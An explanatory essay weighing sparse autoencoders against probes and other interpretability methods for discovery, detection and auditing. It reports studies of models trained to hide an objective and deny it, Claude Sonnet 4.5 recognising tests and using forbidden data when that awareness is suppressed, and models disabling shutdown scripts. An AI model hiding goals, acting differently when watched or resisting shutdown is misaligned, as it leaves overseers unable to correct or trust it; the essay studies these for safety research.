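In discovery, the researcher starts with only a question, such as what makes people click on a headline, and looks for a concept that answers it. Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have named it as the answer beforehand, even if the concept is familiar. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is but not that it predicts clicks.

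A linear probe can't show that surprise is related to clicks unless someone has already labeled examples for surprise. An SAE produces a list of candidate concepts without labeled examples. The list covers a wide range of concepts but is short enough to search, so a researcher can pick out the latents related to clicks and read their descriptions.

Peng and colleagues also argue that mistakes do less harm in discovery. A latent for surprise that missed half of all surprising headlines would be a poor detector, but it could still give a researcher the idea that surprise predicts clicks. The researcher could then label the headlines for surprise directly and check whether those labels predict clicks, without using the latent again.

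This check catches wrong suggestions but not missing ones. If the dictionary has no latent for surprise, or the latent fires too erratically to show any relation to clicks, the method won't suggest to the researcher that surprise and clicks are related. That may be acceptable in social science, where even one good hypothesis is useful. It is more serious in a safety audit, where people may take finding nothing as a sign that a model is safe.

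### Flaws in a dataset

The one positive result in the DeepMind team's experiment on harmful requests was something they had not been looking for. Smith and colleagues examined the latents that best separated the harmful requests in HarmBench from the harmless ones in Alpaca. One of the best seemed to respond to question marks. They then checked the data and found that only Alpaca contained questions, while all the harmful examples were instructions. A probe could therefore have separated the two datasets without detecting harm.

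Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed this with linear probes alone, unless they had read the examples by hand. But Kantamneni and colleagues had found that logistic regression could also reveal a similar flaw in their dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, and Smith and colleagues guessed that it would have worked for them too. An even simpler classifier that counts words and punctuation marks would probably have been enough, since it would have given the question mark a large weight.

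Similarly, a latent for ungrammatical text led Kantamneni and colleagues to mislabelled sentences in CoLA, but logistic regression also found mislabelled sentences. In both cases the SAE mainly saved time. Its latents were already separate and mostly had descriptions, so the researchers could read a short list instead of working out what a set of examples had in common.

Smith and colleagues point out that this use doesn't require an SAE for the model researchers eventually want to probe. The flaws are in the data, so researchers can find them with a small open model that has public SAEs before training a probe on a larger one. This avoids most of the work of using SAEs, but it also means that finding such flaws is weak evidence that SAEs describe a model correctly.

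### Hypotheses from labelled text

Peng and colleagues' main example of discovery comes from *Sparse autoencoders for hypothesis generation*, which the same five researchers published earlier in 2025, with Rajiv Movva as first author. It starts with a collection of texts that each have a number or label attached, such as headlines with a measure of how many people clicked on them. The method has three steps:

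1. Represent each text as a single vector, called a text embedding, and train an SAE on these vectors.
2. Select the latents that best predict the number or label.
3. Have a language model describe the selected latents, and treat each description as a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks".

The SAE trained on headlines learned latents for protests, direct requests, economic inequality and cats, among others. One trained on speeches in the US Congress had latents for tax cuts that benefit the wealthy and for criticism that Congress does nothing.

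A linear probe is less suited to this task because it combines properties into a single direction. For example, if surprise adds two units of engagement to a headline and a question adds one, a probe trained to predict engagement learns a direction that is two parts surprise and one part question. The headlines that score highest are surprising questions, and someone reading them can't easily tell which property matters more. An SAE with a latent for each property would give researchers two hypotheses they could test separately. This separation doesn't help with detection, because a user who only wants to predict engagement can use the mixed direction as it is.

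Peng and colleagues report that the method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, and that raters found its hypotheses more helpful. The alternatives included prompting a language model, topic models, counts of words and phrases, and using the entries of the text embeddings without an SAE. Using the embedding entries directly is a weak baseline, since single entries rarely have a clear meaning. Prompting is a stronger baseline, and it may improve as language models get better at reading large collections of text.

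This is still the best evidence that SAEs are good at discovery, because the study compared them with several other methods and the researchers could check the hypotheses without relying on the SAE. It doesn't show that the latents match features that a model uses, because a latent can lead to a good hypothesis about headlines even if it is just a convenient way to group them.

Researchers have also applied similar methods to text that language models write. In another study, Movva and colleagues looked for properties that predict which chatbot responses people prefer, using data of the kind that developers train on. People chose toxic responses surprisingly often and tended not to choose responses that emphasised environmental sustainability. Developers would want to know about both patterns before training a model on such preferences. Tjuatja and Neubig compared two sizes of the open model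 OLMo 2 and found that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would", which few people would have thought to test for.

Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda helped write DeepMind's negative results on SAEs. They also contributed to a toolkit for analysing data with SAEs, which appeared in December 2025, after their team had moved away from basic research on the method.

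### How a model plans a rhyme

The position paper's other main example concerns a model's own computation. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The latents of these transcoders are computed from the activations at one layer and help reproduce the outputs of later layers. Peng and colleagues treat transcoders as a kind of SAE, since both learn sparse latents without labels.

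In one case, the model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues looked at the latents active after the first line, before the model had started the second. One represented words that rhyme with "it", and another represented "rabbit". The model had apparently chosen the rhyme first and then written a line that led up to it. Interventions on the model confirmed this.

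The latent's precision mattered because one that responded to animals in general would not have shown that the model was already representing a particular rhyming word.

In another case, the model added 36 and 59. One active latent represented sums of a number near 40 and a number near 50, and another represented sums ending in 5. The first narrowed the size of the answer and the second determined its last digit, which together give 95.

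A linear probe could have tested whether the model plans its rhymes. Researchers would collect many couplets written by the model, take the activation at the end of each first line, and train a probe to predict the last word of the second. Nobody would need to label the data, because that word is already in the text. But somebody would first have to suspect that the model plans ahead. Many people might, though few would guess that the model adds numbers by combining a rough sum with a last digit.

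These cases are better evidence about models than the work on headlines is, because interventions can show whether a latent affects what the model writes. But the cases were selected, so they show that the method can find a correct explanation, not how often it does.

### A model with a hidden objective

Safety researchers would most like to discover objectives that a model is hiding. In 2025, Marks and his colleagues built a test of this called an auditing game. As Marks describes it in *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, they gave auditors a model with odd habits, such as always putting chocolate in recipes and naming Python variables in a style that Python programmers avoid.

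These habits had a common cause. The researchers had trained the model to believe that reward models, which score responses during training, rate such behaviour highly even though users don't like it. They had also trained it never to admit knowing about these biases. Someone who looked only at the model's behaviour might have taken the habits for unrelated quirks, but its internal activity showed that the concept of reward-model bias was active when the habits appeared and influenced the output.

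Smith and colleagues said they were most excited about using SAEs for this kind of exploratory debugging. But Marks acknowledges that some behavioural techniques also worked well in the game, and that he and his colleagues did not show that interpretability was the most effective way to win it.

The game may also have been easier than a real audit because the researchers planted the objective deliberately. If they taught it to the model through documents about reward-model biases, an auditor who could search the training data might find those documents without looking inside the model. An objective that developed by accident might leave no such evidence in the training data, and might not correspond to a latent with such a clear description.

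### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic examined a real model in this way for its release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fortune (2025) reported that the model often detected when someone was testing it. This makes safety tests harder to trust, since a model might behave well partly because it detects the test.

The investigation in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* combined discovery with steering. The researchers first looked for latents whose activity on honeypot prompts, which tempt a model to misbehave, increased during training. The news site Transformer, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, reports that representations of "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger. They were also active on a series of emails designed to trick the model into blackmail.

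The researchers then inhibited representations related to evaluation awareness while the model ran, which generally made unethical behaviour more likely. In one scenario, the model had to train another model and had access to user data marked "do not use". It normally excluded the data, but when the researchers inhibited the latent for fake or suspicious content, it used the data and noted that doing so violated the policy.

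Finally, Anthropic tested whether these latents could predict the model's behaviour when nobody interfered with it, using 10 responses from an earlier version of the model to each of 100 honeypot prompts. Among responses that did not mention being in a test, four latents predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but only weakly. Evaluation awareness therefore seems to explain a small part of the differences between responses.

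An SAE is hardest to replace in the first step, because researchers can compare thousands of latents before and after training without deciding what to look for. In the second step they already have a concept, so they can also use the difference in means between artificial and realistic prompts. Difference-in-means steered slightly better than SAE latents on AxBench. Anthropic used SAEs alongside other methods, and describes its techniques as a mix of supervised and unsupervised.

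Evaluation awareness was not really unknown, either. Sonnet 4.5 sometimes mentioned it. In a scenario about polluted water near a mine, for example, it replied that this appeared to be a test and refused to continue. Researchers who had read such replies could have calculated a difference-in-means direction for evaluation awareness and measured it throughout training. They would have learned that the representation grew, but not whether other concepts grew too. With the SAE, researchers could search many latents at once, and they found that suspicion was among the concepts that had grown significantly on these prompts.

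The meaning of the latents is less certain. Conditions that made the model less likely to mention a test also tended to increase misbehaviour, so Anthropic couldn't tell whether the internal representation or mentioning the test restrained the model. A latent for suspicious content might also help a model notice that something is wrong with a request, whether or not it is being tested. Inhibiting that latent could then cause misbehaviour in ordinary use too. Anthropic adds that the results don't require strategic deception, since recognising a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles. Even with these representations inhibited, Sonnet 4.5 behaved no worse than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1.

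Anthropic reports that the internal representations of the later Claude Sonnet 5 can largely distinguish evaluations from real use, although this has had only modest effects on the model's behaviour. Researchers could detect this distinction with a linear probe, so the finding doesn't show that Anthropic still relies on SAEs for its audits. Evaluation awareness was by then a known concept, which weakened the case for using an SAE to study it.

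### Does the division fit the record?

Peng and colleagues distinguished between known and unknown concepts after most of the results were available. Critics of SAEs had already noticed much the same pattern, so it is not just something that supporters wanted to see. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues mentioned auditing and hypothesis generation as promising exceptions, and Nanda said that the few successes were either contrived or in discovery. But nobody had predicted the pattern and then confirmed it, and Peng and colleagues also produced one of the two main successes in their position paper.

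The study by Kantamneni and colleagues fits the division less well than Peng and colleagues suggest when they present it as a test of detecting known concepts. Most of it was such a test, but it also searched for misleading patterns and wrong labels. Those searches were discovery tasks, and the SAE had no clear advantage over logistic regression in what it could find.

Sparse autoencoders may seem better at discovery than at detection and steering partly because of how researchers tested them. Detection and steering have standard baselines, while many discovery studies report interesting findings without testing whether a simpler method would have found them too. The work on hypothesis generation is an important exception.

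Sparse autoencoders have also had some success with known concepts, such as the steering results of Arad and colleagues and Goodfire's detection of personal data at Rakuten. Peng and colleagues seem to have softened their position in response to results like these. According to the reference list of *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), their paper was originally titled "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts". The conference version drops the second half of the title, and they now mention increasingly positive results on known concepts.

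An SAE can still suggest a concept, which a probe can't do, however good either one is. How useful that is depends on whether other unsupervised methods can do it with less work. Without training an SAE, researchers could group activations with a clustering algorithm, or give a language model the data and ask what stands out.

Peng and colleagues also consider the objection that the most important problems, such as detecting deception or stopping a model from helping with bioweapons, involve known concepts. They reply that many fields have questions without a known answer, such as which symptoms in medical records predict a patient's outcome, or what information judges use to set bail. This is a good argument for using SAEs in medicine and social science, but a weaker one for making them a priority in AI safety, unless the most serious dangers turn out to be ones that nobody has thought of.

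### Known concepts without labelled data

Marks disagrees that unexpected problems are the main reason to do interpretability research. In the discussion of DeepMind's results, he guessed that such problems account for only about 35% of the research's expected value. He thinks most of the value lies in problems that people can describe but can't get the right data for.

In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks argues that developers can usually train a model to behave as they want if they have suitable examples and can judge its behaviour on them. He therefore doubts that interpretability will beat standard methods on problems that are easy to produce and recognise. His argument would explain the poor results on detection and steering at least as well as the division between known and unknown concepts does, because those tests supplied plenty of labelled examples.

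Interpretability might help when developers can't get the examples they need. Marks describes a classifier meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. All the X-rays with pneumonia come from one hospital and all the others from a second, so the classifier learns to recognise the hospital. The obvious solution is to collect X-rays of both kinds from both hospitals, but that might mean moving sick patients.

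A more worrying case is a model that pretends to share its developers' goals until it is certain it can act against them. Developers can describe this behaviour but may be unable to produce an example of it, because every test they write might reveal that it is a test. A well-behaved model and a pretending one would then act the same way on all the available data. Here, as in the previous case, the researchers know the concept, so under Peng and colleagues' division they would use something other than an SAE. But a linear probe would not work either, because no examples separate the concept from everything else.

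One reader doubted that this problem would arise often if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. Marks himself recommends trying to get better data first, because that is often simpler. The objection is strong for ordinary concepts, since a language model can now write examples of them for almost nothing. It is weaker for a model that can tell artificial situations from real ones, as Sonnet 4.5 often could. Marks suggests changing such a model's belief that it is being tested, which is close to what Anthropic tried when it inhibited the latent for suspicious content.

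### Removing a gender cue

Marks and colleagues had already tested the idea on a small problem in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses in short biographies, using activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. They wanted it to detect profession instead, without using any biographies of female professors or male nurses.

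Their method, SHIFT, first identified the 67 latents that most affected the classifier's output. A person then looked at where each latent fires and which words it promotes, and judged that 55 had nothing to do with profession. Many of these concerned gender. The researchers turned off the 55 latents and, in a second version, also trained the classifier a little more on the original data.

Tim Hua later showed, in *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, that this problem has a much simpler solution. He deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained an ordinary linear probe on the remaining text. The table gives the results on a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Gender accuracy measures how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The worst group is the one of the four gender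 and profession combinations that the classifier labels least accurately.

| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons turned off, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Gendered words deleted, layer 4 | 86.5% | not given | not given |
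| Gendered words deleted, layer 1 | 93.7% | not given | 89.2% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with further training nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data. A comparison with neurons shows that the SAE mattered. Marks and colleagues could not run SHIFT on neurons, because almost none had a meaning that a person could judge, so they used gender labels to choose which neurons to turn off. Even with those labels, this worked much worse than SHIFT.

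But deleting words worked just as well at layer 1, without an SAE. At layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, it was less accurate than SHIFT. Someone with only the original training data could not have measured which layer was better on balanced data, so the comparison slightly favors word deletion. Even so, word deletion takes only a few lines of code and got most or all of the benefit.

Hua also found that SHIFT depended heavily on latents for individual words. Ten of the 55 latents came from an SAE on the token vectors that enter the model's first layer. Turning off only those ten gave a profession accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, nearly as good as turning off all 55. Turning off the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. The later latents therefore contributed to the effect, but they may also have responded mainly to words such as "she".

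In a reply to Hua's post, Marks agreed with the criticism. He distinguished whether a method works as intended from whether it beats the alternatives. SHIFT had worked as intended, since turning off latents removed the gender cue. But he worried that it might have worked only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, in which case it would fail wherever word deletion fails. He saw only very weak evidence that it would work more generally. He also pointed out that SHIFT can reveal a misleading cue that nobody has noticed, whereas a person has to know about a cue to delete the words that express it.

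That last advantage is a form of discovery, so SHIFT involves both known and unknown concepts. A person reads a list of latents to find out what the classifier relies on, then turns some of them off. However, the experiment doesn't test discovery well, because the researchers had built the gender cue into the data and so knew what to expect.

Marks argues in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* that researchers can validate an insight by using it to solve a problem, even a toy one, that no one else can solve. By that standard, the biographies no longer validate SHIFT, yet researchers have kept using the biographies. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) had turned SHIFT into an automatic test of SAE quality. The test compares the original classifier with one trained on balanced data and scores how much of the gap between them the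 SAE can close. With the figures in the table, SHIFT without further training would close (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 86%.

One version of that test chooses the latents with a probe trained on gender labels. This is a reasonable way to compare SAEs, but it uses the labels that SHIFT was supposed to do without. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a newer way of selecting latents matches or slightly beats SHIFT on the biographies in three language models. But beating SHIFT on this dataset doesn't show that the latents can do anything that deleting words can't.

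Work on harder problems has begun. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks describes a method for controlling what a language model learns from its training data. Models trained to write insecure code often start to misbehave in unrelated ways. With this method, a model learned to write insecure code while becoming up to ten times less misaligned than one trained normally on the same data. This supports his case for interpretability, but not necessarily for SAEs, since other ways of finding the unwanted directions might also work.

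Hua suggests using SHIFT to improve a probe for deception. A model can deceive without using any particular words, so deleting words would probably not help. If SHIFT improved the probe, he would regard that as conclusive evidence that SHIFT, and SAEs more generally, are useful in practice.

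## Was it right to move effort to other methods?

SAEs could be useful and still have received too much effort. A researcher who spends a year improving them can't spend that year on something else, so the choice should depend on how much another year of SAE work would add compared with the best alternative. The first public SAEs for a popular model let many people do new research, but a slightly more accurate set may add very little.

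### What the DeepMind team regretted

Google DeepMind's essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) gives the team's fullest account of its change of direction. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and now thought it had made "significant tactical errors". It believed it would have progressed much faster by judging its work on practical tasks instead of on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

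The team had hoped that SAEs would turn any activation into something a person could read. In the six months after Anthropic's October 2023 paper, it learned little about whether they could. Researchers showed that SAEs still worked on very large models, and they found designs with less reconstruction error at the same sparsity. But perfect reconstruction, though it would have been excellent, was unrealistic, and nobody could tell what a partial improvement would let an SAE do that it couldn't do before.

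The team learned more from testing SAEs on tasks. Its experiment on harmful requests contradicted its prediction that SAE probes would generalise better, and results on unlearning were also poor. SAEs worked better for discovery. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, whom the team supervised, were using SAEs to study hallucinations when they found latents that seemed to fire on a named person or thing only if the model could recall facts about it, and others that seemed to fire only if it couldn't. Steering with these latents made models invent answers instead of saying "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to easy questions. The researchers had not searched for latents that affect refusals, so the steering results were good evidence that they had interpreted the latents correctly.

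The December wording presented the team's move away from SAE research more clearly as a matter of priorities than the March 2025 post did. The team had made the change because SAEs did not seem "useful enough to justify the field's levels of investment". It still called them a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, but advised people who already know what they want to study to build a dataset for it instead.

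The criticism of the old measures is convincing, since SAEs can reconstruct activations well without finding the true directions. It is harder to judge whether evaluating SAEs on tasks would have led to much faster progress, because we can't test how 2024 would have gone differently.

### Trying simple methods first

The team now starts from a goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when someone tests them. It then picks a proxy task, a measurable version of the problem in a current model. Researchers try the simplest methods first, including prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning. They design a new method only if these fail. When they explore without a task in mind, they aim to check after about two weeks whether they have found anything a task could confirm.

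In one of the team's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down while it was solving maths problems, occasionally even after being asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's reasoning and concluded that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When the prompt said that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The team did not need to look at any activations. But the group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown despite the same clarification, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

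Steering gave the Google DeepMind team a more direct comparison with SAEs. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%. According to the Google DeepMind team, the best method was a steering vector computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The team says that in 2024 it would certainly have predicted that SAEs would make this easier. It also notes that SAE probes for personal data performed worse than other probes when the data were only in English, which supports the suspicion that Goodfire's result at Rakuten depended partly on other languages.

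The team thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual work, could plausibly arrive within two to five years, so it especially values research that would pay off by then. It accepts that people who are confident AGI is much further away have less reason to hurry.

### SAEs as a tool rather than a research topic

On 22 December 2025 the same team released a much larger collection of SAEs. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of ten Gemma 3 models, a basic and a chat version at each of five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. At four depths in each model there are SAEs with up to a million latents. The collection also includes crosscoders, which learn one set of latents for several layers. In the announcement, the team repeats that it has made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

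The new SAEs use two of the known repairs, a version of the Matryoshka loss and a frequency penalty. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemma Scope 2*, the release's technical paper, that an aggressive version of the penalty removed all latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. They also fine-tuned the chat SAEs on replies written by the models, which the original Gemma Scope had left out.

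McDougall and colleagues say they are interested in using SAEs to debug strange behaviour and trace computations, but less excited about designing new kinds of SAE. They add that researchers still don't agree on a reliable way to measure an SAE's quality.

This division of labour makes sense because, although training a full set of SAEs takes much more compute than fitting a probe or a steering vector, only one team has to do it. Once the SAEs are public, anyone can try them on a new problem with little more compute than it takes to run the model. Using an existing SAE can therefore be worthwhile even if spending a year improving one would not be.

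Researchers elsewhere also kept using SAEs. McDougall and colleagues say they made the release in response to a "surge" of work that used SAEs to study how models carry out complex behaviour. *Latent Terms* (May 2026), a paper about search models that represent texts as vectors, called SAEs a common tool in interpretability. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (June 2026) describes training more of them. This suggests that the method survived, but it doesn't measure how much of the field's time or money still goes to it.

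Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), also from June, calls SAEs "a valuable tool" for studying safety-relevant behaviour and describes two practical problems with them. An SAE works on one token at a time, so even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of active latents. Many of these latents concern syntax or particular words, which an auditor rarely cares about.

Kevin Der and colleagues averaged the activations over a whole turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. In one test conversation, a user asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, and the assistant wrongly answered 95. The strongest latents of an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest latent of the new SAE was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

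A language model judged that the new latents described a turn more completely than ordinary latents 77% of the time. But the new latents were less specific. The judge used them to pick the right turn out of ten 74% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary latents. Both figures compare one SAE with another, so they don't show that an auditor would learn more from the latents than from asking a language model what went wrong in the conversation. Anthropic presents the results as preliminary.

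### Sparse weights instead of sparse activations

Other researchers still aimed to explain a model's computations but stopped relying on SAEs. Lee Sharkey's group turned to decomposing a model's weights, which determine what it computes and stay the same from one input to the next. The group tries to write the weights as a sum of simple components, only a few of which should matter for any one input. The switch suggests that the group doubted SAEs, but it is not evidence that decomposing weights works better.

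Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's 2024 paper on SAEs, later worked on training models to be easier to interpret, rather than analyzing them after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) kept only the largest weights after each training step and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was left, so each neuron was connected to few others.

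The models learned to write Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string, the researchers looked for a circuit, which is the smallest part of the model that could still do the task. To test whether the model needed a component, they fixed it at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

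The whole circuit for closing a string has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention step then copies the type of the opening mark to the place where the string ends.

Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by detecting opening brackets and averaging the result over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that in a very long list the average would become too small, and the model would then close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model made this mistake when they tested it, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Few SAE studies have produced such a clear test, in which researchers used an explanation to predict an error that nobody had seen.

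The circuits that Marks and colleagues built from SAE latents had thousands of components and hundreds of thousands of connections. Gao and colleagues contrast their own circuits with these, but the models and tasks were different, so this is not a controlled comparison. Their sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to explain a whole leading model.

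The researchers did make a first attempt to explain existing models, by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and learning to translate between their activations. In one test, they changed the sparse model's quotation-mark component and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, which made the ordinary model much more likely to write a single quote. They point out that each translator can be viewed as an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so even this alternative uses a form of SAE to explain an existing model.

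### Descriptions in ordinary English

The strongest competitor to SAEs at discovery appeared in May 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaced the list of latents with a written description. Kantamneni had led the tests of SAE probes on 113 datasets, and Marks was also a co-author.

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation x and writes a description of it. The second reads only the description and produces a reconstruction x̂. Training lowers the average of

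‖x − x̂‖²,

which is also the first term of the SAE loss. There is no sparsity penalty, and the description takes the place of the dictionary. The first model learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for descriptions that lead to good reconstructions.

This loss doesn't require readable English, and in some early experiments the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on ordinary summaries of the text that had produced each activation. After this step alone, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance, and further training raised the figure to 60–80%. Rewording the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the models were probably not passing information in a hidden code.

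A description can express a relation that would be hard to read from a list of separate latents. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that, well before writing any Russian, the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker despite the English prompt. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

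The researchers also compared NLAs with SAEs in a version of Marks and colleagues' auditing game, with an AI agent as the auditor. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the documents that taught the model about reward-model biases, but failed with an SAE trained on other text. This time, both the NLA and the SAE were trained on generic text.

Agents with the NLA could find the root cause even without the training data. SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the test. They revealed individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. When agents could search only the early training data, which contained the documents about the biases, a plain text search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

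This is the best evidence that effort spent on other methods could produce something better than an SAE at what SAEs do best. However, it comes from only one model, which had a planted objective. The NLA also had the advantage of starting as a copy of that model, which had already been trained on the documents, while the SAE had only the activations. An auditor of a real model could use the same advantage, but some of what the NLA wrote may have come from that training rather than from the activation. The result also depended on the layer, since NLAs trained at a later layer never mentioned reward models.

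NLA descriptions also contain many false claims about the text the model is reading, and the rate of false claims did not fall during training. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur over several tokens are more likely to be true. SAE labels can be wrong too, but a person can check a label against the passages where the latent fires. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used SAE latents to check the NLA's descriptions.

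*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that an SAE first learns its parts and somebody names them later, while an NLA uses words from the start. This difference is much of the NLA's appeal. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* says that SAEs taught the company a great deal, but that trained researchers had to interpret their output carefully.

Predictive concept decoders combine sparse concepts with written answers. According to *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay linked to the paper that introduced them, one network compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts. A second network sees only this list and has to predict the model's behaviour or answer a person's questions about it. The essay argues that sparse concepts are valuable because people can inspect them, not because they solve superposition. It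 recommends keeping the sparse list but training it to be useful for answering questions, since a list that reconstructs activations well is not guaranteed to be useful for this.

### The case for full understanding

In its essay, DeepMind also gave up the larger goal of fully working out how a network computes its answers. Gao defended that goal a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives small clues that can mislead. He likens complete understanding to a proper debugger, which shows at once which assumptions were wrong. This matters most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as they would if a model were hiding its aims.

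Gao's second reason is that future AI may be very different from today's. If developers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working.

Gao also rejects the idea that such research has no way to measure progress. In one strict test, researchers use the written explanation of a feature to predict its activity, put the predicted values into the model, and check whether the model still performs well. A vague description would fail, even if it could earn a good auto-interpretability score. Gao says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests anyone has devised. That leaves plenty of room for improvement, but researchers can't rank methods that all score zero, so for now they have to use weaker tests.

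One reader doubted that full understanding was possible even in principle. The reader argued that a person can't hold all the details of a large model in mind, and that answering a single question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in the model. The reader also wondered how Gao's programme would differ from the practical one if he settled for answers that are merely more reliable. Still, the reader liked most of the research Gao proposed and wanted it to continue.

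Gao and Google DeepMind's team disagree less than the titles of their two essays suggest. The team thinks most additional researchers would achieve more elsewhere, but it wants ambitious research to continue as long as it shows its value on tasks. Gao's work on brackets comes close to meeting that standard, since it correctly predicted a failure.

Gao's argument does not require more work on SAEs either. Most of the directions he recommends are other methods, including his sparse models and weight decomposition. Someone could reject DeepMind's practical turn entirely and still agree that the field had put too much effort into SAEs.

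### Can researchers predict which work will pay off?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to how the DeepMind team chooses its projects. He argued that curiosity drives many of the most important discoveries and that their value is nearly impossible to predict. Newton and Darwin could not have said how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. Researchers who consider only work they expect to be useful within ten years may never attempt anything comparable.

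The DeepMind team had anticipated this objection in its essay and wrote that it might be true. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven research to do, but think some of the field should do it. They also expect too many people to choose it, because researchers enjoy it. They think knowing which ideas are great is harder than persisting with one. Rohin Shah added in the discussion that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements.

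The essay's main example gives Ngo some support. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic began its work on Sonnet 4.5 by wondering what would happen if someone steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The team did not start from a carefully chosen task. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a final result, but not especially helpful along the way. DeepMind's team replies that his group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

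Ngo's objection is a weaker defence of the SAE research of 2024, because much of that work aimed to improve two metrics rather than to explore open-endedly. The researchers who did it later decided that they had learned little from those metrics.

### Tasks can mislead as well

The obvious danger of using tasks as measures is that they become less informative once people optimise for them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit statements such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every serious deception. The team suggests continually asking how the task might differ from the real goal, testing on new kinds of data, and replacing the task when it no longer fits.

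A reader of the essay thought that tasks based on current models could favour the wrong methods. One simple way to extract a secret is to force a model to begin its answer with words like "My secret plan is" and let it continue. This works well now, but a more capable model might detect the trick. The reader suggested teaching a model about the trick and then comparing methods again. A method that reads activations might do better than the simple one on that test. A co-author agreed that artificial models are good for testing a specific prediction like this, but preferred real ones where possible.

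A supporter of Gao's essay raised a related problem. If developers use an interpretability method to find bad behaviour and then change the model until the warning disappears, the behaviour may persist in a form the method can't detect. Better understanding might let developers fix the cause instead. The problem arises whether the warning comes from a probe or an SAE latent, so it supports seeking deeper understanding in general rather than using SAEs in particular.

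Goodhart's law is at least as strong an objection to the earlier practice, because reconstruction and sparsity were also proxies, and were further from anything people wanted to do. A practical task at least allows a direct comparison with simple methods. The choice of training objective is a separate question. NLAs are also trained to minimise reconstruction error, but their creators then tested them on an audit. DeepMind's team thinks it left this kind of practical test too late with SAEs.

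### One team or the whole field?

The change looks right for the DeepMind team. The team had the skills to work on problems that few others could study, and it had found no practical task on which another year of improving SAEs seemed likely to help. It also released Gemma Scope 2, which made it easier for others to keep using SAEs.

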